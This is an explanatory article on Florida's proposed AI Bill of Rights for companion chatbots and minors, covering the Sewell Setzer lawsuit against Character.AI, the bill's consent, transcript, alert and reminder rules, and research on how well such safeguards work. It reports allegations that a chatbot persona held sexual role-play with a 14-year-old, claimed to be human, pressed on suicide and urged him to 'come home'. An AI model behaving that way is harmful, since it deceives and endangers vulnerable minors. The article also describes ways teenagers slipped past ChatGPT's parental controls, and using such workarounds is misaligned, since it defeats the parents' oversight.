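# Ron DeSantis's proposed rules on AI chatbots and minors in Florida

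## The death of Sewell Setzer and the governor's response

In December 2025, Florida governor Ron DeSantis proposed letting parents read their children's conversations with AI chatbots, set the hours of use, and receive alerts from the company when a child's behavior is concerning. The resulting bill would also have required a parent's consent before a minor could hold an account on a companion chatbot platform. The Florida Senate passed the bill twice in 2026, but the House never voted on it, and it has not become law.

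### Companion chatbots and the teenagers who use them

A companion chatbot is an AI system built to sustain a personal, continuing conversation that meets a user's social needs. The user picks or designs a character, then tells it about the day, talks through a worry, or plays out a scene from a favorite show. People use a companion for the conversation itself, whereas they usually stop using a search engine or homework tool once they have an answer. The distinction is blurry in practice because both kinds of product run on large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it). A teenager can confide in ChatGPT as easily as in a character on Character.AI, the platform in the Setzer case.

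The number of teenage users is hard to estimate. Politicians and reporters most often quote a figure from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The group, which campaigns for children's safety online, found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once and that over half did so at least a few times a month. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey's definition of a companion included ChatGPT and similar assistants as well as dedicated apps, although Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey report, told respondents to exclude homework helpers and voice assistants. Only about one in three teenagers had used a companion for social interaction or a relationship, including friendship, romance and practicing conversation.

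McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 teenagers for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. They found that 64% used chatbots, but only 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

Surveys from 2026 report higher figures. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a March survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found that 37% of those who used AI had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or about a third of all the children surveyed. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, reports that 77% of teenagers have used a chatbot or companion in their free time and 47% do so at least weekly, but it does not separate the two kinds of product. *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts*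 (2026), from the mental health charity The Jed Foundation, gives the highest estimate of emotional use, with more than half of middle and high school students turning to AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed.

The samples and questions differ too much for these figures to show growth over time. "Over 70%" is a fair estimate of the share of teenagers who have tried some kind of chatbot. The share who rely on one for emotional support is smaller and much less certain, anywhere from an eighth to a half.

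### What Garcia alleges happened

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, at age 14. The fullest account of his last year comes from his mother, Megan Garcia (2024), in *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, which opened her lawsuit that October. It gives only her side, and no court ever tested its claims.

Sewell began using Character.AI on April 14, 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. At the time, the company rated the app as suitable for children 12 and over. By May or June he was spending much more time alone in his room, and he quit the school's junior varsity basketball team. He slept badly, and his school cited him six times for lateness. He paid for the $9.99 monthly subscription with a cash card meant for school snacks. When his parents took his phone away, he looked for old devices he could use to log in.

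Most of Sewell's conversations were with characters modeled on figures from *Game of Thrones*, chiefly Daenerys Targaryen. Garcia alleges that several characters engaged in sexual role-play with him although he had mentioned his age in the chats, and that the Daenerys character professed love for him. She also alleges that after he wrote about suicide, the same character repeatedly returned to the subject, asked whether he had a plan, and, when he voiced doubts, replied that they were no reason to hold back. In their last exchange, shortly before his death, Sewell promised to "come home" to the character, and it urged him to do so as soon as possible. Within the role-play, those words describe lovers reuniting, but Garcia reads them as encouragement to die. A jury would have had to decide how much weight to give them.

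Character.AI let users rewrite a character's replies, and some of the messages Garcia recovered were labeled "edited". She could not tell whether the original wording had been more or less harmful.

Garcia says Sewell's parents saw his decline but looked for its cause in the wrong place. They had kept him off the internet until he was older and had warned him about strangers and bullying. If they thought of AI at all, they thought of it as a kind of creative game. In November and December 2023 he saw a therapist five times. The therapist, who knew nothing of Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder and advised less time on social media. On February 23, 2024, after trouble at school, his parents confiscated his phone until the end of the school year. Garcia learned only after his death that he had then tried to reach the app through her Kindle and her work computer. She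 claims that neither parent knew the "true nature" of such products or suspected that this one was causing his troubles, which is a narrower claim than never having heard of the app.

Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the platform had no way to alert an adult when her son wrote about suicide (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She also said she had still not seen all of his final messages, because the company was treating them as trade secrets.

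### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando on October 22, 2024. She named Character Technologies, the company behind the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet. She later dropped Alphabet from the suit. Both founders had worked at Google before they started the company. In August 2024 Google rehired them in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it a license to the company's language model.

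Garcia's case relied mainly on three groups of claims. Under product liability, a maker is liable for harm that its defective product causes, even if it took reasonable care. Garcia said the product was defective because it had no age checks, its characters had human mannerisms, and it offered no way to block indecent content. She also claimed that the company had failed to warn of the dangers. Her negligence claims alleged that the company was careless toward users it could foresee harming. Under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, she argued that the company misled users, since many characters insisted that they were real people and some were labeled therapists or psychologists.

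The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case. When ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that everything the plaintiff alleges is true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Judge Anne C. Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of the case proceed in her *Order* (2025), signed on May 20.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because the chatbot's output is speech that users have a right to receive. Conway agreed that a company may assert its customers' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer vendor challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But the defendants still had to show that the output is speech, and they relied on comparisons with video games and social media, which are protected. Conway replied that the comparison depends on how a chatbot resembles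 those media, since courts protect them for the ideas they express. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech."

Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any human being makes an expressive choice when a platform hands its decisions to a language model. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output is speech "at this stage". She did not hold that it is unprotected, and the company remained free to argue the point again on a fuller record. Garcia later told senators that the court had "so far rejected" the First Amendment arguments, which accurately describes the outcome of the motion but somewhat overstates the reasoning.

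Conway ruled that Garcia could sue for product liability over design choices, such as the missing age checks, that had made the harmful conversations possible. Garcia could not sue over the content of the messages, because courts do not generally treat ideas or words as products. Conway also allowed the negligence claim to proceed. She saw no support for the theory that the company owed Sewell the duty a hospital owes a patient in its custody, but found it enough that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

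Google stayed in the case on the theories that it had supplied a component of the product and had knowingly assisted the company's wrongdoing. The founders, who are California residents, disputed the court's jurisdiction over them, and Conway gave Garcia time to gather evidence on that question. Conway permanently dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because Garcia had alleged no physical contact and the conduct was aimed at her son, outside her presence.

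The companies agreed to settle the case before trial. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother's lawsuit over son's suicide* (2026) reports that a court filing disclosed the agreement on January 7, 2026. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that it also covered the two founders. Conway dismissed the suit, and according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the parties had 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause. The filings did not disclose the terms. No court decided what caused Sewell's death, whether any defendant was to blame for it, or the question about speech.

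### Other lawsuits and the evidence of wider harm

Garcia's suit was one of several. The same defendants agreed to settle with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers told Legal Newsline that the settlement in principle covered every claim they had brought against Character.AI over injuries to minors. In August 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his life. OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to direct people to professional help, but that its systems had at times not "behave[d] as intended in sensitive situations", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. These cases suggest that a chatbot can make a vulnerable teenager's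 situation worse, but they cannot show how often it happens, since families sue only after something has gone badly wrong.

Surveys reach far more teenagers but have trouble establishing cause. The Jed Foundation surveyed 5,500 students and found that those who use AI while in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. Its research head, Kayla Anderson, cautioned in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether AI use worsens distress or distressed students seek out AI. Asking about a student's history also doesn't establish whether the suicidal thoughts or attempts came before the AI use. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina who was not involved in the survey, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest AI use and distress may each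 influence the other.

Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey has the same problem. Among children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. But "AI" included search summaries and image generators, so the comparison is weak evidence about companion chatbots in particular. A more direct measure is the 17% of children using chatbots who had seen something from one that they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Of those, 33% told a trusted adult and 53% did not.

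Children report that unwelcome content is fairly common, and emotional reliance on chatbots is associated with poor mental health. This evidence does not establish how often chatbots cause serious harm, and the number of teenagers they have pushed toward self-harm is unknown.

### The announcement of December 4, 2025

DeSantis presented his plan a month before the settlement, at a press conference in The Villages, a retirement community in central Florida, with Garcia there to speak in support. Character.AI had already announced in October that it would bar minors from its chatbots, according to WLRN's *Florida legislator proposes bill to place 'common-sense guardrails' for AI chatbots*, and Robb dates the end of open-ended chat for minors to November. A Florida law would therefore matter mainly for other companies and for holding Character.AI to its decision.

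WUSF's *DeSantis proposes Florida AI bill of rights to address 'obvious dangers'* quotes Garcia as saying, "It's not too late to protect millions of other children in our state." DeSantis spoke more broadly, warning that AI could bring on "an age of darkness and deceit" and that human nature would create "huge temptations" to misuse it. He said states had a responsibility to set guardrails so that the technology "isn't hurting our kids", and he also mentioned families, businesses and the elderly. The specific charge that chatbots manipulate children came from Garcia, who had told the Senate in September that they had manipulated and sexually groomed her son.

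DeSantis's chosen remedy reflects the concern that parents cannot see what is happening. Florida Governor's Office's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025) lists parental access to a child's conversations with a large language model, control over when the child can use the platform, and notice to parents of "concerning behavior". Garcia's account and some of the survey evidence support that concern. McClain and colleagues found that only about half of parents said their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they used them.

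DeSantis objected that some members of Congress wanted to block state regulation of AI, which he said would "take away the rights of states" to protect their residents. President Trump had called in July for a single federal standard. Martinez notes in *Mind the Gap* that Congress had introduced many AI bills but enacted no comprehensive statute.

Both Republicans and Democrats in Florida were concerned about companion chatbots. Christine Hunschofsky, a Democrat in the state House, proposed a separate bill that month that would require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and direct users to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. DeSantis's plan reached the legislature on December 22, 2025, as Senate Bill 482, the "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights".

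## What the bill required of chatbot companies

Senators rewrote parts of Senate Bill 482 before passing it on March 4, 2026. The approved text, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), lists residents' rights, including a parent's right to supervise and limit a child's use of AI. The list has little practical effect because the bill created no new rights and residents could exercise those listed only under existing law. The binding duties are in two later sections, one on minors who use companion chatbots and a shorter one on bots in general. Both would have taken effect on July 1, 2026. The bill returned in April as SB 2-D, and the staff summary in the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) for that version lists the same chatbot duties.

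### Which chatbots fell under the rules

DeSantis had asked for parental controls over a child's conversations with a large language model. The bill applied them only to companion chatbots. It defined a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in ordinary language, gives adaptive, human-like responses, and is capable of meeting a user's social needs by doing three things:

- retaining information about past conversations and the user's preferences, to personalize the exchange and encourage further use;
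- asking unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to the user;
- sustaining an ongoing dialogue personalized to the user.

The word "and" joins the three capabilities, so on the most natural reading a chatbot must have all of them. The version filed in December, the Florida Senate's *SB 482* (2026), was broader. It used California's definition, in which human-like features and the ability to sustain a relationship are only examples of how a chatbot might meet social needs. The narrower wording appears in the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), dated February 20 and prepared by the Appropriations Committee's staff.

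The bill also excluded four kinds of product:

- chatbots that people use only for customer service, a business's internal work, research or technical help;
- characters in video games and theme parks that keep to the subject of the game or park;
- simple voice-controlled speakers;
- AI teaching tools that a school provides.

A character on Character.AI is the clearest example of a companion chatbot. The Daenerys character, as Garcia describes it, closely fits the definition because it kept up a relationship with Sewell and brought up emotional subjects itself. None of the exclusions applies. But a company might have avoided the bill's requirements by redesigning its characters so that they never asked about feelings first. It could then have argued that they no longer met the second condition, even though teenagers could have become just as attached to them.

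A general assistant with memory, such as ChatGPT, is much harder to classify. It can remember a user's preferences and keep up a personalized conversation, which meets the first and third conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on what "unprompted" means. If a student mentions failing an exam and the assistant asks how they are coping, OpenAI could call that a response to what the student wrote, while the state could reply that the student never asked to discuss feelings. A court would also have to decide whether just being able to ask such questions is enough. The exclusion for work and research tools would not help OpenAI much, because it covers only chatbots used solely for those purposes.

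Lawyers have been more confident that the California wording reaches some general assistants. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, conclude that it probably does, because the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its maker intended. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, thinks it might also reach "study buddy" programs that give students emotional support. Florida's senators dropped that wording, which gave the makers of general assistants a plausible but uncertain defense. They also exempted study tools, but only if a school supplied the tool and it was not designed to simulate friendship, so the same program would lose the exemption if a teenager downloaded it at home.

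The bill excludes a video game character from its rules if the character talks only about the game, as a shopkeeper selling swords would. The character loses the exclusion if it discusses mental health, self-harm or sexual material, or if it keeps up a conversation on unrelated topics, such as the player's day. Even then, the rules apply only if it meets the main definition. A character that gives a suicidal player the number of a crisis line arguably "discusses" self-harm, so a studio could lose the exclusion by adding a safety feature.

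The smart speaker exclusion covers stand-alone devices that follow voice commands but do not sustain a relationship with the user or produce output "likely to elicit emotional responses". A speaker that sets timers and reads out the weather qualifies, but one that runs a modern chatbot and stores information about its owner probably does not. The bill does not specify how emotional the response must be, so telling a good bedtime story might disqualify a device.

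The bill also left some doubt about how it applied to services that offer companions alongside other features. Its duties covered any platform that let people use companion chatbots, and the consent rule applied to the whole account. A social network that added a few companion characters might therefore have needed a parent's permission for every minor's account, even if the minor never talked to the characters.

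### Parental consent

The bill would have required companion chatbot platforms to stop minors from opening or keeping accounts without a parent or guardian's consent. This added to the three parental powers DeSantis had listed in December. With consent, a child of any age could have used a companion chatbot. HB 3, Florida's 2024 social media law, is stricter for children under 14, whom it bars from certain social media accounts even if their parents approve. It requires consent at 14 and 15 but not at 16 and 17.

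The consent rule applied to existing accounts, so a 16-year-old who had used an app for two years would have needed permission to continue. It could also apply to someone who had never signed up, because the bill counted a person as an account holder if the platform recognized them by a unique identifier and knew, or had reason to believe, that they lived in Florida.

One parent's consent was enough, and the bill did not provide for disagreements between parents. It did not specify what form the consent should take or how to confirm that the adult was the child's parent. It also did not require platforms to verify users' ages.

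If a platform let a minor hold an account, the bill treated this as a contract between them. The drafters did not explain why, though HB 3 also frames its consent rule around contracts. Under a separate provision, a platform with minor account holders would count as doing business in Florida, so that the state's courts could hear a case against it even if it was based elsewhere.

### What a consenting parent could do

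A parent who consented would have gained five powers over the child's account:

1. To receive copies of all past and present conversations between the child and the chatbot.
2. To limit how long the child could use the chatbot each day.
3. To choose the days of the week and the hours when the child could use it.
4. To block contact between the child and other people on the platform.
5. To receive a timely alert if the child told the chatbot of a desire or intent to harm themselves or others.

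A parent's right to copies of a child's conversations had no exception for older teenagers or sensitive subjects, and the bill did not require anyone to tell the child that a parent could read them. A parent could have obtained a 17-year-old's conversations about sexuality or trouble at home on the same terms as an eight-year-old's.

The bill's harm alert was narrower than the one DeSantis proposed. He wanted companies to notify parents of "concerning behavior", which could include sleeplessness, withdrawal from friends or a growing attachment to a character. Under the bill, none of these would have triggered an alert unless the child also expressed a wish or intent to cause harm. The narrower trigger would have given companies a clearer rule and probably produced fewer false alarms, but parents would not have been alerted to the earlier signs. The bill also set no deadline beyond "timely",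 so it is unclear whether an alert the next morning would have been soon enough.

### Closing accounts and deleting data

The bill required a platform to close any account that it treated as a minor's when targeting content or advertising, unless a parent had consented. This requirement relied on the company's own records. If a company's advertising system had placed a user in an audience of 13- to 17-year-olds, the company could not plausibly claim to have thought the user was an adult.

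The account holder then had 90 days to dispute the closure, for instance by showing that they were 18. Unless they succeeded, the platform had to close the account at the end of the 90 days.

The platform also had to close an account within five business days if the minor asked, or within ten if the consenting parent asked. After any of these closures, it had to permanently delete all personal information it held about the account, unless state or federal law required it to keep the data.

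### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

For every minor's account, whatever settings the parent chose, the platform had to disclose that the user was interacting with AI. It also had to show a notice at the start of each conversation, and at least once an hour after that, reminding the minor to take a break and that the chatbot was not human.

California already had a similar rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires a reminder at least every three hours when the company knows that the user is a minor. If a teenager talked to a character for three and a half hours without a break, a company doing the minimum would show four reminders under Florida's bill (at the start and after one, two and three hours) and one under California's law (after three hours). In a 50-minute conversation, only Florida's bill would require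 a reminder, at the start. These counts exclude the disclosure that the chatbot is AI, which both measures also require.

Florida's bill had a second notice rule that covered adults as well. The operator of almost any bot would have had to tell users at the start of a conversation, and every hour, that they were not talking to a human. The only exception was for bots used only by a business's employees for internal work. An airline's customer service bot would have needed the notice even though it was not a companion chatbot.

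### Sexual material and suicide

The last duty for minors' accounts was to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from producing "material harmful to minors" or encouraging the minor to do what such material depicts. A reader might expect this to include messages that encourage suicide, but the bill took the phrase from an existing law on pornography. Under the Florida Statutes' *Age verification for online access to materials harmful to minors* (2024), material is harmful to minors only if it meets three tests:

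- The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the material as a whole appeals to the prurient interest, meaning an unhealthy interest in sex.
- It depicts or describes specified sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors.

Because the material must meet all three criteria, the duty covers only sexual content. Written descriptions count, so it could have applied to the explicit role-play that Garcia alleges. A character that told a child it loved them or discussed methods of suicide would not have been covered.

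The bill dealt with suicide mainly through the harm alert, which would have notified a parent of what the child had written but not limited the chatbot's replies. It otherwise referred to suicide only indirectly, by allowing a company accused of failing to block sexual material to offer evidence of its safety controls, including its procedures for detecting signs of harm. The bill did not require such procedures, although in practice a company could hardly have sent alerts without some way of detecting what children wrote.

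Unlike the Florida bill, California's SB 243 gives parents no right to consent, read conversations or receive alerts. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to anyone, adult or child, unless it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer them to a crisis service. It must also publish details of the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. A state could adopt both California's rules on how a chatbot responds to a child in Sewell's position and the Florida bill's measures to inform the child's parents.

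California has since moved closer to doing so. In September 2026 it enacted a second law, SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors with stricter ones. Most of the new duties begin on July 1, 2027. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong, who cover the law in more detail, write that a company that finds a credible and imminent threat must either alert a linked parent or offer the child a direct connection to a crisis line. On their reading, a company could comply without telling a parent, whereas Florida's bill would have entitled a consenting parent to the alert.

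### Penalties and the cure period

A company would have broken the rules on minors' accounts only if it acted knowingly or recklessly. The bill did not define either word, but in ordinary legal usage, a company acts knowingly if it is aware of what it is doing, and recklessly if it disregards a serious risk. An honest mistake about a user's age would not have broken the rules. The requirement for an hourly notice from bots in general had no such condition, so even an accidental failure could have led to a penalty.

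The state's Department of Legal Affairs, which the attorney general heads, could have sued companies for up to $50,000 per violation, plus legal costs. The usual maximum under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act is $10,000 for a willful violation. A court could have added punitive damages if a company showed a consistent pattern of knowing or reckless conduct.

A minor could also have recovered up to $10,000, plus legal costs, in a suit brought on the minor's behalf within a year of learning of the violation. The bill left other legal remedies in place, so the $10,000 cap would not have limited a wrongful death suit like Garcia's. California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation claim the greater of $1,000 per violation or their actual losses.

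The version that passed allowed the department to give a company 45 days to correct an alleged violation before suing. The version filed in December had no such cure period. The department could choose whether to offer one, and could consider how many violations there had been, how often they had occurred, and whether they put people at risk. If the company fixed the problem and proved it, the department could not sue over that violation, but it could refuse the company a cure period in future. It could not offer a cure period to a company that had willfully or knowingly disregarded a user's age.

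Suppose a platform has labeled 200 Florida accounts as minors' accounts for advertising, has no parent's consent for any of them, and knowingly leaves them open after the 90 days have passed. The bill did not specify how to count violations. If each account is one violation, the maximum civil penalty is 200 × $50,000, or $10 million. If a court treated the whole failure as a single violation, the maximum would be $50,000, and if it counted every missed hourly reminder separately, the total could be far above $10 million. The minors could claim another 200 × $10,000, or $2 million, if all of them sued in time and each could recover the maximum once. The platform would probably not qualify for a cure period, because it had labeled the accounts itself and so knew the users were minors.

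A company whose reminders stopped working after a software update would be in a much better position. The failure would become knowing or reckless only if someone at the company learned of it, or ignored obvious signs of it, and let it continue. If the department then notified the company on September 1 and granted a cure period that day, the company would have until October 16 to repair the reminders and show that they worked. Doing so would protect it from a suit by the department, but perhaps not from one on behalf of a minor, since the bill did not extend the cure period to those claims.

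## Whether the rules would protect teenagers

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, put the supporters' case in the Miami Herald's *House speaker failed Florida’s parents by blocking AI Bill of Rights*. He argued that the bill would give parents clearer authority over children's access to manipulative chatbots and set protections that most families assume they already have. For the rules to protect a teenager in practice, five things would have to be true:

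- The platform can tell that the user is a minor.
- A parent takes part and uses the controls.
- Harm alerts are accurate and arrive in time.
- Reminders that the chatbot is not human weaken the child's attachment to it.
- The protection is worth the privacy that teenagers lose.

Much of the evidence comes from ChatGPT, to which OpenAI added parental controls in September 2025. These controls resemble several that Florida wanted, though ChatGPT may fall outside the bill's definition of a companion chatbot.

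### Telling who is a minor

Because the bill did not require age verification and penalized only knowing or reckless violations, a platform could have asked for a date of birth and believed a false answer. Martinez argues that the consent rule would in practice require platforms to verify ages. Some cautious companies might have done so, but the text the Florida Senate passed gave them little reason to look for minors.

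Another Florida bill, SB 1344, took the stricter approach. In *An act relating to companion artificial intelligence chatbots*, its sponsor, Burton (2026), proposed freezing every existing companion chatbot account on July 1, 2026, until the operator verified the user's age. Operators would also have had to verify every new user's age and link each minor's account to the account of a parent whose age had been verified. They could have used any commercially reasonable method to verify ages. SB 1344 covered only chatbots whose primary purpose is to simulate companionship or therapy, so it would probably not have applied to ChatGPT.

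A stated age is easy to fake, and software that guesses a user's age has not solved the problem. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belonged to someone under 18 and apply extra safeguards if so. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a test of this system. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts on puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually wrote that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

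TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the system also placed some adults in teen mode, and that they objected to giving up private information to get out. Neither source measures how often either error occurs. OpenAI could catch more teenagers by having the system place users in teen mode on weaker evidence, but it would then misclassify more adults.

Supporters of the Florida bill could reply that a company would have trouble claiming it didn't know a user was a child when the user had discussed being 13 with its chatbot. A court might well find the company reckless. But this would only protect children who mention their age, and only after they have used the adult version for a while. Verifying everyone at the start would catch more of them, but it would also require every adult to prove their age before a private conversation. In *How Policymakers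 Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) rejects age verification as an ineffective idea borrowed from social media law and prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

### Whether parents would take part

Many parents leave optional controls switched off. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* reports adoption of 51% on tablets, 47% on smartphones and 35% on game consoles. On Instagram, fewer than 10% of teenage users had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022, according to a Washington Post report cited by Social Media Today. These figures do not cover chatbots, and the Instagram one is old, but they give little reason to expect most families to seek out such tools unprompted.

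Florida's consent rule had an advantage here, because a minor could not have had an account without a parent's consent. But it is much easier to get parents to consent than to supervise. A parent could have agreed in a few seconds and never set a time limit or opened a transcript.

Many parents would also have been deciding with little information. According to *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots*, a summary of the Pew survey, over a quarter of parents were unsure whether their teenager used chatbots. Common Sense Media (2026) found that more than four in ten children aged 9 to 17 said no parent or guardian had ever talked to them about AI safety.

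Parents who do use the controls may find them easy to get around. ChatGPT lets parents set "Quiet Hours", when the teenager cannot use it. In Common Sense Media's tests, the block held until the tester changed the device's time zone. Parents can also set "Study Hours", when ChatGPT is supposed to tutor the student instead of supplying answers, but a student could get around this by deleting a short prefix from the message. The teenager also chooses whether to link their account to the parent's, and can unlink it at any time.

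A law could fix some of this. The Florida bill gave parents the power to limit hours, so a platform that knowingly let children get around the limit by changing a clock setting would have risked a lawsuit. It could hardly have let a minor remove the parent and keep the account, either. A teenager who opens a second account as an adult is harder to stop, because the platform has to detect the false age.

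Limits on hours also may not be what parents need. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) describes existing controls as mainly limiting whether, when and where a child can use AI, and argues that controls may work better if they respond to the content of each conversation. Florida's proposal would have let parents see that content in transcripts, but they would have had to read a lot of ordinary chat to find the part that mattered.

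### Whether alerts would arrive in time

The harm alert was meant to spare parents from reading their children's conversations with chatbots. To send one, a company needs software that recognizes dangerous messages, usually a classifier trained to estimate how likely a message is to express, for example, an intention to self-harm. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system flags the conversation, and the company may have a person review it before contacting the parent.

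A low threshold for alerting parents catches more children in danger but produces more false alarms. Suppose a platform has 100,000 minors' accounts and 500 of those children express a real intent to harm themselves in a given month. If the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it sends 450 correct alerts and 995 false ones. Fewer than a third of the parents who receive an alert have a child in danger, even though the classifier looks accurate. These numbers are invented, but false alarms are a problem whenever a classifier looks for something rare. Companion chatbots make detection harder because users write fiction with them. A character may threaten suicide when the child has no such intention, and a child may hide a real intention inside a role-play.

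Published tests of parental alerts mostly show missed cases. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) posed as a child on a ChatGPT account linked to a parent's email inbox and tried prompts in seven categories. Physical harm triggered alerts more often than any other category, but only intermittently, while privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware triggered none. The inconsistent alerts for physical harm would matter under Florida's bill, which concerned harm to the child or to others, but the lack of alerts for fraud or malware would not matter much. An AI model wrote the initial prompts, so the alerts might work better or worse with real children.

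Common Sense Media ran a larger test between July and September 2026. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and explicitly described a suicidal, self-harm or eating disorder crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received an alert.

OpenAI later said that alerts start working about three hours after the accounts are linked. That could explain some of the missing alerts, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer than that. Half of the invented teenagers had eating disorders, which Florida's phrase "harm to self" might not have covered in any case.

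The same testers received four alerts on accounts that they had used for weeks. Before OpenAI launched its teen version in August, they sent 990 prompts from one account. Psychiatrists had judged 541 of those prompts serious enough to call for a crisis resource. The account triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after. A second account, tested after the launch, also triggered two, both within an hour. One alert can reasonably cover many messages, so these results don't mean that the system caught only 2 of 541 emergencies. But three days is far too long to wait for an alert, and Florida's requirement that alerts be "timely" would have helped.

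Common Sense Media infers that the alerts depend on an account's history more than on the severity of a message. This is plausible, but the accounts that triggered no alerts were on the free tier and the others were paid, so the test cannot isolate the cause. Faster alerts are possible. In the group's tests of mental health apps built for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

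None of these tests measured how often parents receive false alarms. The closest evidence is that ChatGPT offered crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD that the psychiatrists thought needed none. If alerts to parents were as indiscriminate, many parents would soon stop reading them.

Even when an alert is correct, its usefulness depends on what the parent does next. A parent might sit with the child, call the 988 crisis line or arrange professional help, but might also panic or punish the child. The two alerts after the launch did not include the date or time of the conversation. Florida's right to transcripts would have let a parent look for what the child wrote, which is probably the best argument for combining alerts with access to transcripts.

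### Whether reminders weaken attachment

The hourly notice rests on the idea that a child will grow less attached to a chatbot if the chatbot keeps reminding them that it is not a person. Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, dispute this in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, people in relationships with chatbots already know that their companions are artificial and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it cannot judge them or gossip about them, and confiding strengthens the attachment.

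Their more serious worry is that isolated users who feel a chatbot is their only support may feel lonelier when told that it is not human. In *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo warns that a vulnerable user might even think of suicide as a way to "join" the chatbot. This is a hypothesis drawn from related research and a few deaths, and no experiment has shown that reminders have this effect. The two researchers call for more study of when and how to send reminders, and accept that reminders may be useful in some settings.

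Teenagers' own accounts support the claim that knowing a chatbot is artificial does not prevent attachment to it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as relevant to teenagers. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief over companions they knew were artificial. People who post about such relationships are unlikely to be typical, so the posts show that this happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

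In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 adults discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on how much they trusted the chatbot, how strongly they believed they were in the right, or whether they wanted to repair the relationship. The experiment involved adults and a single short conversation, and did not measure attachment, so it is only indirect evidence about a teenager who has used a companion chatbot for months.

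Some experiments suggest the opposite. The Debrief describes one in which participants felt less close to a conversation partner when they knew it was AI. PsyPost, describing what appears to be the same research, reports 334 participants for the part that varied the label. In an experiment with 22 adults, also covered by PsyPost, people disclosed more to a chatbot introduced as human than to one introduced as a chatbot, which counts against the idea that people open up because they know it is a machine. But learning that a stranger is AI is different from being reminded repeatedly that a companion is AI when one already knows it.

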